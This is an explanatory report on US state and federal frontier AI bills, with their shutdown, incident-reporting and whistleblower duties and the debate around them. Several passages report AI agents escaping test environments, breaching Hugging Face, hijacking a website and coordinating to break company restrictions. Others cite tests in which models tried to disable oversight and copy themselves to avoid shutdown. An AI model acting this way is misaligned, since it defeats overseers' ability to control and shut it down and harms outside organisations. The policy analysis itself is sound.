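# Shutdown, incident-reporting and whistleblower provisions in frontier AI bills, and what they change inside AI companies

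## The three duties and the company rules they touch

Frontier AI bills are proposed laws for the small group of companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Much of their content requires companies to publish how they test their models and what they plan to do about severe risks. Since 2024, many of these bills would also regulate more of a company's internal operations by requiring it to keep the ability to shut a model down, report serious incidents to the government, and leave employees free to warn outsiders. Some American states have enacted some of these requirements. Congress has bills covering all of them but had enacted none as of early December 2026.

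### Models, weights and who holds them

Laws on frontier models usually define them by the amount of computation used in training. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A foundation model is one that learned from a broad data set, produces many kinds of output and adapts to a wide range of tasks. Later rounds of training count toward the total, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts a training run of that size, and can therefore come under the law before it has a finished model.

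California's law uses the same number. The amount of computation that went into a model is only a stand-in for what the model can do, which is what lawmakers worry about. Another bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), uses the cost of the computing instead.

Training a model produces its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. Copying the weights costs a tiny fraction of what it cost to produce them, so a thief who gets the file has most of what the developer paid for. Both California's law and the FRONTIER Act therefore require large developers to explain how they protect weights they have not released.

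Many frontier models are offered as a hosted service, with the weights kept on computers that the developer owns or rents. The developer can stop such a model by cancelling accounts or turning off the servers. Other developers publish their weights for anyone to download. They can still close their own service, but they can't shut down the copies on other people's machines. They may also never find out what those copies are doing, which would limit the incidents they can report.

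Before either kind of release, the developer's own staff usually use the model for the company's work. At that stage there are no customer accounts to cancel, and the public may not know the model exists, but it can still do damage. One of the larger differences between the bills is whether they cover this internal use or apply only from release.

### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a company's written rules for testing its models for severe risks and deciding how to respond to the results. Developers began writing these frameworks voluntarily. The newer laws call them "frontier AI frameworks" and focus them on "catastrophic risk". In California's law and the FRONTIER Act, that means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve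 the model helping someone make a weapon of mass harm, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

A framework might handle the risk of biological weapons as follows. The company first sets a capability threshold, for instance that a model can give expert-level help in making a dangerous pathogen. Its staff, perhaps with outside specialists, then test the model with questions and tasks that such a project would involve. If the model comes close to the threshold, the framework calls for safeguards, such as filters that block the relevant requests, tighter security around the weights, and release to fewer customers. Finally, a decision-maker, such as a named executive or a committee, reviews the test results and safeguards and decides whether to release the model.

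All three duties depend on a decision-maker, the part of a framework that is easiest to overlook. A shutdown needs someone with the authority to order it, an incident report needs someone who can declare that an incident has happened, and an employee's complaint has no effect unless it reaches someone who can act on it.

California's law makes this kind of private document legally binding. In its analysis of *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the topics that a large developer's framework must address. These include thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the response to critical safety incidents, and the management of risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents the company's oversight. The committee also notes that the bill prescribes no particular standard for any of these topics. The company sets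 its own standards, and the law requires it to publish and follow them.

### The duties, with an example of each

The first duty, which the press calls a "kill switch", covers several controls in the AI Kill Switch Act. A covered company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend a single account or pattern of use, or shut the whole system down. The bill would separately give the government power to order such steps after an incident. Without that power, a law could require companies to have the controls but leave every decision about using them to the companies.

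In June 2026, export controls imposed by the Trump administration forced Anthropic to remove public access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). The Department of Commerce rescinded the controls at the end of the month. No shutdown law was involved, and members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the decision. Still, withdrawing hosted models from the public under government compulsion is the kind of act the bills are meant to cover.

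Incident reporting is the most familiar of the three duties, since airlines and hospitals have had versions of it for decades. The developer must tell a public authority when one of its models is involved in an event that the law lists as serious. For example, if an intruder copied the weights of an unreleased model, customers would not notice, and the developer would have strong commercial reasons to keep quiet. The FRONTIER Act would require it to tell the Department of Commerce. The laws differ on which events count, the deadline and who receives the report, but they all aim to inform someone outside the company.

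The weakness of a reporting duty is that the company itself decides whether a reportable event has happened. Whistleblower protection gives the government a second source of information. Suppose an engineer who tests models for dangerous capabilities finds that her employer released a model without a test promised in its published framework, and she tells the California Attorney General. SB 53 protects her from retaliation if she has reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law's requirements. The framework is a plan for the company's staff, but it also gives insiders a standard to measure the company against. Without it, she would have had a much harder time naming a violation.

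### From SB 1047 to the end of 2026

This line of legislation begins in California, where the legislature passed SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill on the largest models, in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, then convened a working group of experts, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, included much of the group's advice. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

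Goodwin, a law firm, describes SB 1047 as the stricter version of California's new law, SB 53, in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* explains that earlier proposals would have mandated third-party audits and a shutdown duty, or "kill switch", and that SB 53 contains neither. SB 53 also dropped the protection for contractors who blow the whistle. It kept incident reporting and a narrower whistleblower protection for employees, the two duties that have since spread.

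New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. Its whistleblower provisions begin on 1 January 2027, and its framework and audit duties begin a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws together amount to a national standard in practice, because developers will operate their models in all three states and are unlikely to build separate compliance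 programmes for the rest of the country.

Congress has often considered these duties separately. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which went to a House committee in May 2025. On 4 June 2026, he and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft includes published frameworks, audits, incident reports, a ban on retaliation against whistleblowers, and a three-year preemption (displacement by federal law) of state rules on how developers build models. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours.

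Its sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), while the safety rules for frontier models became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. That bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists no whistleblower section and names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets of the bill's preemption clause. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would therefore displace state reporting duties, and a developer's employees would need to rely on another federal law for whistleblower protection.

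On the same day, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached the AI platform Hugging Face. Moran also has a bill that covers only incident reporting. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would have developers report to the Secretary of Commerce.

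| Measure | Duties it contains | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Incident reporting, whistleblower protection | Law, in force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Incident reporting | Law, in force from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Incident reporting, whistleblower protection | Law, in force from 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 |
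| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (H.R. 3460) | Whistleblower protection | Pending in House committee since May 2025 |
| Great American AI Act | Incident reporting, whistleblower protection | Discussion draft of June 2026, since split into separate bills |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Shutdown capability, incident reporting, emergency orders | Pending in House committee since July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Incident reporting, emergency orders | Pending in House committee since July 2026; Trahan is rewriting it |

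Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Lieu wants his bill passed in the "lame duck" weeks between the November election and that date. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that it was still in the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, and that the AI Whistleblower Protection Act had yet to receive a markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. Obernolte had hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December floor vote on a combined package. On 4 December, the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported no vote on any of these measures and no clear consensus on which ideas could reach final legislation. The AI measure with the best chance of moving before January seems to be a chip-export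 measure that members of both parties want to attach to the annual defence bill.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January, when Lieu joins the House leadership. President Trump prefers that the industry police itself and can still veto what they pass. Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would preempt only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and Trahan may go ahead without him. The version that the next Congress takes up may therefore differ a good deal from the July text, and it may take nearly the opposite approach to preemption.

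Supporters of the three duties argue that companies that warn their own products could cause a catastrophe should not be the only ones who know when something has gone wrong, or the only ones who can decide to shut down a model. Opponents argue that the duties would add to developers' costs and legal risk, and would let officials interrupt an industry in which the United States is competing with China. They also say nobody has yet shown that the duties would improve safety.

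## The case that the duties protect the public

Supporters of the three duties include members of Congress from both parties, whistleblower advocates, AI safety groups and, at least on incident reporting, OpenAI. They disagree on much, but their arguments share four steps. Developers see the dangers of a frontier model before anyone else. They have commercial reasons to keep quiet about those dangers or to press on despite them. They have promised to act responsibly, but they can withdraw a voluntary promise. The law must therefore ensure that a model can be stopped, require developers to tell the government about serious incidents, and protect employees' freedom to warn outsiders.

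### What insiders know and why they may keep quiet

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act depends most directly on the first two steps. Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the Senate version in May 2025 with Democrats Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz and fellow Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley. In *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Sen. Chris Coons, 2025), Coons says he has long worried about "how much more tech companies know" about the harms of their products than regulators, independent researchers and the public do. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that endorses the bill, adds that a developer's own technical staff are "the first to spot dangerous vulnerabilities or safety gaps".

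This is hard to dispute before a model's release, when few people outside the company can use it. It is less certain once a model is running on its own. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover that more than 1,000 of its agents had reached the internet and were working together to break the company's restrictions. A developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, and its engineers can't warn anyone about it, so some supporters want the law to require monitoring as well.

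In *Prompting Congress to Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, National Whistleblower Center chair Stephen Kohn condemns "rushing to place unsafe technology into the markets" to beat competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives them another commercial reason to avoid bad news. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* describes a case that fits the argument well. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents hijacked a German website and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. Company officials learned of this weeks before it became public but kept it to themselves, and outsiders had no legal right to hear about it sooner. The officials may have had reasons besides money, and a single case can't show how common such silence is.

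Grassley's own concern is employment contracts. In 2024, whistleblowers wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, about OpenAI's nondisclosure agreements. According to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, they alleged that the agreements required staff to get approval before disclosing anything to federal authorities and to give up any whistleblower reward. OpenAI says it has since fixed the agreements. Grassley wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about them. In *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Sen. Chuck Grassley), he argues that too many people in AI "feel they're unable to speak up when they see something wrong". The National Whistleblower Center points out that workers in nuclear and airline safety already have whistleblower protections specific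 to their industries.

### Why supporters don't want to rely on promises

Meta and OpenAI have pledged to halt development if they could not make a model safe, and Anthropic made a similar pledge in 2023, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, accused all three companies of taking no meaningful steps to honour these pledges. That goes too far, since *'A billion deaths'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training twice in less than three months and that Anthropic temporarily halted training of some unreleased models.

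The pauses don't settle the argument, however, because each company decided for itself when to stop and could decide when to start again, and its competitors had no obligation to pause. Even under California's law, a company could weaken the framework it has to follow. The accord that six technology executives signed with President Trump in September has a similar weakness. The Associated Press reports that it is voluntary and relies largely on measures such as internal and external auditors.

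### How the three duties support one another

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, the sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act, start from the fact that no federal rule requires a developer to keep a working means of stopping its model. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu says that systems that once answered questions now take actions, such as carrying out financial transactions, and can "even resist human intervention". Moran describes the aim as "making sure humans keep the capability to control the technology we build".

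They also want to give the government a clear procedure. They say in their announcement that the Department of Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" to take Anthropic's models offline in June. Their bill would name the official in charge and provide a range of responses, from slowing a system to shutting it down. This argument should appeal even to people who thought the June order was a mistake, since a statute could also limit when officials may act. Some supporters of a kill switch, including Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would leave companies in control of it.

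The duties are meant to work together. Suppose an engineer finds in the logs that a model working for customers has ignored a command to stop, and she tells her managers. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, attempts to evade a shutdown can trigger government action, so the company would have to report the event to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown, and the company could comply because the law would already have required it to maintain the controls.

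If the engineer's managers decide that the event was a harmless bug and report nothing, the department has no reason to act and the controls stay unused. The engineer can still go to the government herself, but she is much more likely to do so if her employer can't legally fire her for it. Whistleblower protection is therefore a backup for the reporting duty, and the shutdown power depends on both. The sponsors would also require companies to preserve forensic records, so that investigators could later determine whether the managers were right.

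No single measure in force or pending in Congress would require the shutdown and the report and also protect the engineer. The AI Kill Switch Act covers the shutdown and the report, but the engineer's protection would have to come from the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Lieu cosponsors. California's SB 53 has no shutdown duty.

The bill may well not cover the Hugging Face breach, the event that did most to bring attention to it, although the sponsors say in their announcement that the bill addresses the breach. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing, whereas the breach began inside an OpenAI test of an unreleased model.

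Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 and won a seat in Congress in November. He wants a kill switch, whistleblower protection, testing and audits, and warns that society could "sleepwalk into a disaster", according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026). His campaign received more than $3 million from Public First Action, a group that gets substantial funding from Anthropic. When his opponents criticised the money, Wiener answered that the group backed him because he was the first lawmaker to introduce and pass AI regulation.

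Governor Gavin Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047, has moved somewhat closer to Wiener's position. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he asked state agencies how California could require a kill switch and widen incident reporting to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents". He acted after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations.

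Many supporters deny that the duties would slow the industry. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which backs the AI Kill Switch Act, says "Brakes are the reason cars go fast" and predicts that developers who can shut down their agents will ship faster and win customers. In *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu compares the bill to car crash testing and says it would not slow model development. At an October event covered by MeriTalk, he and Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, both supported a kill switch and rejected a slowdown.

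Beall's prediction has not yet been tested. The sponsors also cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. That is a good reason for a politician to back the bill, but it is little evidence of whether a shutdown would work. When they announced their bills, neither Lieu and Moran nor Grassley and Coons named a finding that would convince them they were wrong. Lieu's claim about speed could at least be checked if the bill passed, by seeing whether developers then took longer to build their models.

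### Developers that ask for binding rules

In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) warned Newsom that a patchwork of state rules "could slow innovation without improving safety". A year later the company was asking for mandatory national regulation. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, writes that AI-accelerated AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments". He urges Congress to act before it adjourns and supports state laws in the meantime, including those of California, New York and Illinois. He also endorses four more California bills, some of which the company had earlier lobbied against, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*.

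OpenAI accepts that if one of its models breaks through another organisation's security during development or testing and gains access to protected systems, the company should have to notify that organisation promptly in writing. It also supports federal reporting of other serious incidents, though it is still working out which ones. It wants developers to monitor their models for behaviour that violates human intent, which would help them catch incidents they might otherwise miss.

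OpenAI offers less on shutdown. Lehane calls for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, but his list of federal requirements includes neither a mandatory shutdown capability nor government power to order a shutdown. He would also limit the rules to the few frontier laboratories and keep them from becoming a policy against open models. Other industry figures go further. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says that most laboratories already have ways to turn their systems off but that lawmakers may need to make this compulsory, according to Antena 3's *Adevărata problemă nu e AI-ul care acționează de unul singur*. FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has endorsed human-controlled kill switches for AI agents.

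These endorsements are decent evidence that the companies can live with the rules, but weaker evidence that the rules would protect anyone else. Critics close to the White House say the large laboratories want rules that raise costs for smaller rivals. A company also risks little by endorsing a reporting duty before the reportable events are defined. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) finds that the whistleblower and liability provisions in OpenAI's policy blueprint depend on the term "severe risk", which the blueprint never defines. The institute adds that a 2022 federal law on reporting cyber incidents still lacks a settled definition of a reportable incident.

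OpenAI says it reconsidered some of the California bills because of a recent jump in its models' capabilities, and it wants obligations to be proportionate to capabilities and risks. By that reasoning, evidence that models were less capable than they now appear would justify lighter rules.

### Supporters who think the duties are too weak

Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates told NBC's *Meet the Press* in September that a kill switch is "not enough". *Bill Gates joins calls for AI safeguards, including legislation* (Ali, 2026) reports that he doesn't oppose one, but his main worry is people who deliberately use AI to do harm, such as a terrorist who wants help designing a pathogen. Osmonbekov quotes him as saying that "kill switches alone would not prevent these tragedies". The model would be doing what its user asks, without malfunctioning, so the developer may see no reason to turn it off until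 people are already dying. Gates therefore wants the law to require monitoring and records that let authorities see how people use the models.

This is a strong objection to a shutdown duty on its own. It is weaker against all three duties together, since an employee could report the misuse, but only if someone noticed it. The records of use that Gates proposes would cover ordinary customers as well as terrorists, which raises a privacy question that a shutdown duty doesn't.

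Gates also says that AI systems do not yet seize computers and resist attempts to turn them off. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which backs the AI Kill Switch Act, points to controlled tests in which models tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves elsewhere to avoid a shutdown. Both claims can be true, because a model can try this in a test without being able to do it in the real world. Gates does not say what would change his mind, but a model that succeeded in the real world would weaken his view that misuse is the more urgent danger.

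*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) argues that late amendments to SB 53, whose provisions are already in force, narrowed the group of people it protects. Connor Leahy of ControlAI supports the AI Kill Switch Act as a step in the right direction but says "more work is needed" on the risk that superintelligent AI causes human extinction.

Sanders and Casar would prevent companies from building such systems. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause on advanced AI development. According to The Standard, the House version generally sets the threshold for an advanced system at 10^25 computing operations in training, a tenth of the figure in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. During the pause, nobody could train or modify a covered system or deploy an unreleased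 one. Individuals who broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison.

Lieu's bill would apply after a company has completed its model and found a serious flaw, which Sanders and Casar think may be too late. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes a new federal agency to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities "like subverting shutdown commands". If a model can subvert those commands, a legal duty to maintain a shutdown switch gives the public little protection.

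What they would ban is hard to define. The summary covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has described the release of GPT-6 Astra as the start of the era of AI that equals human abilities in most fields. If he is right, the summary's wording could cover a product already on sale. According to The Standard, the bill itself sets a higher bar, referring to AI that surpasses human abilities across most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity.

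The pause would end under the bill once the new department was fully staffed and had established its safety rules. This condition depends on the government's readiness and requires no finding about whether the models are safe. Congress could keep the pause going indefinitely by declining to fund the department. The sponsors' summary does not specify what evidence would be enough to lift the permanent ban.

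## The case that the duties burden developers

Opponents of these bills argue that lawmakers will write the duties badly and that the cost will fall on companies that pose little danger. Few argue that a developer should be unable to stop its own model or should hide a serious incident. Whether the opponents are right depends a good deal on which companies each bill covers, and the bills differ on this more than the public debate suggests.

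### Legislating too early and too broadly

On 16 September 2026, Senator John Kennedy sought unanimous consent for his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a kill switch in advanced models. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked the request, as any single senator can. The Turkish broadcaster A News reports that Paul wanted Congress to understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements. He warned that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software. "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" he asked. He also said acting in haste could kill innovation, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*.

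The worry makes sense because a general-purpose model is often a component in other products. The same model might answer a student's questions and check whether two drugs are safe to take together. If a law required AI systems to have a shutdown switch without defining which systems it covered, thousands of software companies would have to build and test a control they would probably never use. Abruptly shutting down a system that a hospital relies on could also hurt someone.

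Kennedy answered that a kill switch is just an emergency shut-off. He admits his bill is imperfect but thinks it necessary, according to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy refused, saying another study could cause further delay.

Paul's objection is a good one against a loosely worded mandate, but the AI Kill Switch Act is narrower. The U.S. House text covers a company only if it earns at least $500 million a year from a system that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop. Very few makers of prescription software could earn that much from one AI system.

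A shutdown order could still affect such a company, though. If it rents a model from OpenAI and the government orders OpenAI to turn that model off, the prescription tool stops too. The bill would require the Department of Homeland Security, when it writes the detailed rules, to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the model. Paul's doctors would not have to build a kill switch, but their software supplier would need a plan in case the model it relies on is shut down.

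His argument about timing is weaker against incident reporting. A committee that wanted to understand these systems would need to know how they fail in practice, and the companies hold much of that information.

### Newsom's case against regulating by size

Governor Newsom, who later signed a law of this kind, made the best-known official statement against one when he vetoed SB 1047. The bill would have covered models that cost at least $100 million and took 10^26 operations to train, as well as versions that another company had spent $10 million or more modifying, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objects that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger. Smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as the ones the bill targeted, or more so, and a law that ignored them might therefore give the public "a false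 sense of security".

He also complained that the bill would have applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether anyone was using the system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do and how quickly they are improving.

These complaints conflict with each other. To cover small but dangerous models, the state would have to regulate many more companies, including start-ups. A law based on capability could in principle cover dangerous small models and exempt harmless large ones, but somebody would have to test each model to find out whether the law applied to it. The main attraction of a compute threshold is that a developer can estimate computation before training starts.

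In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, a line-by-line reply to the veto message, the blogger thezvi argues that the bill mostly required a developer to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. That fairly describes the framework duties, but SB 1047 also had a shutdown duty. In a California State Senate press release, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, called the veto a "dangerous gamble" because catastrophic threats may appear quickly. Newsom had conceded part of this point, writing that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe and might have to act alone if Congress did not.

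A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. He evidently could accept a size test with lighter duties. The veto message is therefore better evidence against basing heavy duties on size than against size tests in general.

Newsom's objection still applies to the FRONTIER Act. The House text would let officials raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so a small, dangerous model would stay outside the law until Congress amended it. The AI Kill Switch Act is closer to the adaptable law he wanted. The Department of Homeland Security would update the definitions every year, taking into account models' capabilities and the cost to small businesses. But a company that falls outside the law today couldn't be sure it would still do so in two years.

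### Which companies the tests reach

None of the federal bills names the companies it would cover, and developers seldom publish how much computation they used. The last column of this table is therefore inferred from what is generally known about each company's size and business.

| Measure | Size of the model | Size of the company | Companies it probably reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million in annual revenue for the heaviest duties | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI |
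| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million in annual revenue for the heaviest duties | The same five |
| Illinois SB 315 | Probably close to California's test | Probably close to California's test | Probably the same five |
| AI Kill Switch Act | More than $100 million of computing | At least $500 million in revenue from the system in the previous calendar year | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google; perhaps Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon |
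| FRONTIER Act, lowest tier | More than 10^26 operations | No minimum | Any company that starts a training run of this size |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | More than 10^26 operations | Over 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | The same five, and perhaps some smaller laboratories |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | More than 10^26 operations | Over 36 months, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | OpenAI, Google, Meta; probably Anthropic and xAI |

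The entry for Illinois relies on DLA Piper's description of the state's law as similar to those of California and New York. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) provides a rough check on the top federal tier by naming OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as the companies that would face the twice-yearly audits in the June draft of the Great American AI Act.

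The AI Kill Switch Act is the hardest to apply, because it counts revenue from the covered technology rather than from the whole company. Meta earns most of its money from advertising and could argue that its AI model brought in less than $500 million. A new model has no revenue from the previous calendar year, so if "technology" means an individual model, a developer's newest and most capable model might fall outside the law for its first year. The new model would be covered at once if "technology" means a product such as ChatGPT. The bill doesn't say which meaning applies, so the department would have to decide by rule.

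The same definition may be broader than its sponsors suggest when they talk about developers. It covers companies that operate a system that includes a covered model, whether or not they trained the model. Microsoft and Amazon sell access to other companies' models, so they could owe duties for models they did not build.

The two measures of computing will also diverge as chips get cheaper. The 10^26 figure is fixed, so more companies will be able to afford a training run of that size, while the AI Kill Switch Act sets its limit in dollars, which will buy more computation each year. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100 in a large training run, needs about 69 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. The two tests therefore match when the chip rents for about $1.44 an hour. The AI Kill Switch Act covers models trained with fewer than 10^26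 operations if the price is higher, and only models trained with more if it is lower.

### What compliance might cost

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, wants Congress to replace state AI laws with a national standard. In November 2025 its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that this would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue Wagener expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate rests on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

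The figure concerns state AI laws in general, and most of the saving goes to the Treasury. Even if those assumptions are right, it doesn't measure what a frontier developer would spend on an audit, an incident report or a shutdown control.

The burden of the FRONTIER Act would depend heavily on the company. A developer at the bottom of the "large" tier has spent $1 billion on AI over three years, or about $333 million a year, but its annual revenue may be only about $17 million. If maintaining a framework, hiring an auditor and paying the necessary staff cost $5 million a year, a figure chosen purely for illustration, that would be 1.5% of the company's AI spending but 30% of its revenue. At the bottom of the "very large" tier, the same sum would be 0.3% of revenue. Those developers would also have to pay for a second kind of outside assessment, but even at several times the price, the cost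 would be small for them.

The complaint about cost is therefore most plausible for a laboratory that trains very large models and has few customers. But its investors have already paid for an expensive training run, and they seem unlikely to refuse to fund the next one over a few million dollars more.

### Published weights and smaller firms

If a law required developers to be able to shut down every copy of a model, a cautious developer would stop publishing its models' weights. Start-ups and universities that build on free models would then have to rent access from a large laboratory on that laboratory's terms. This may be the most serious burden, because it would fall on people outside the regulated companies, and a count of those companies would miss them.

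The AI Kill Switch Act mostly avoids the problem. It applies to companies that operate a system and offer it through a hosted service, an API or something similar, so a developer that only posts model weights for others to download probably falls outside it. The bill also exempts companies that offer a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. But when the department updates the definitions, it would have to consider how developers make their weights available, and the bill doesn't specify whether that should lead to lighter or stricter treatment.

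The FRONTIER Act deals with published weights more directly. It counts making a model available for others to copy or modify as deploying it. Releasing the weights of an existing model could also require a new risk assessment and a public report. These duties would add work before a release but would not forbid it.

The FRONTIER Act leaves unclear whether companies that adapt someone else's published model are frontier developers. Suppose a start-up spends $50,000 fine-tuning such a model (training it further for a particular purpose), and the original training took more than 10^26 operations. On one reading, the start-up has trained a frontier model, because later training counts toward the total, and it has the duties of the lowest tier. On another, it is not a frontier developer because it did not do most of the computation itself. SB 1047 dealt with this through a $10 million minimum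 for modified models, but the FRONTIER Act's definitions contain none. Trahan could remove most of the doubt by adding one to her new version.

Unless it provided otherwise, an emergency order would extend to modified versions of the model it names. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts together with them. A start-up that downloaded the weights on its own would probably not be bound, but one that worked closely with the developer might be.

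For small firms that do train at frontier scale, the lowest tier requires reports on new models and on critical safety incidents, but no annual audit. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation per day, according to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, which lists no lower maximum for small companies. A fine too small to matter to Google could close a start-up. A court or prosecutor might well show restraint, but a company can't count on that when it plans its budget.

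### Fifty sets of rules

Even a sensible duty becomes expensive if every state writes its own version. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, backs the FRONTIER Act because it would set uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", according to a press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. At a Washington event in December, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, warned that states might define AI products differently. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Schruers thinks inconsistent rules burden smaller businesses most and could lead some services to leave a state.

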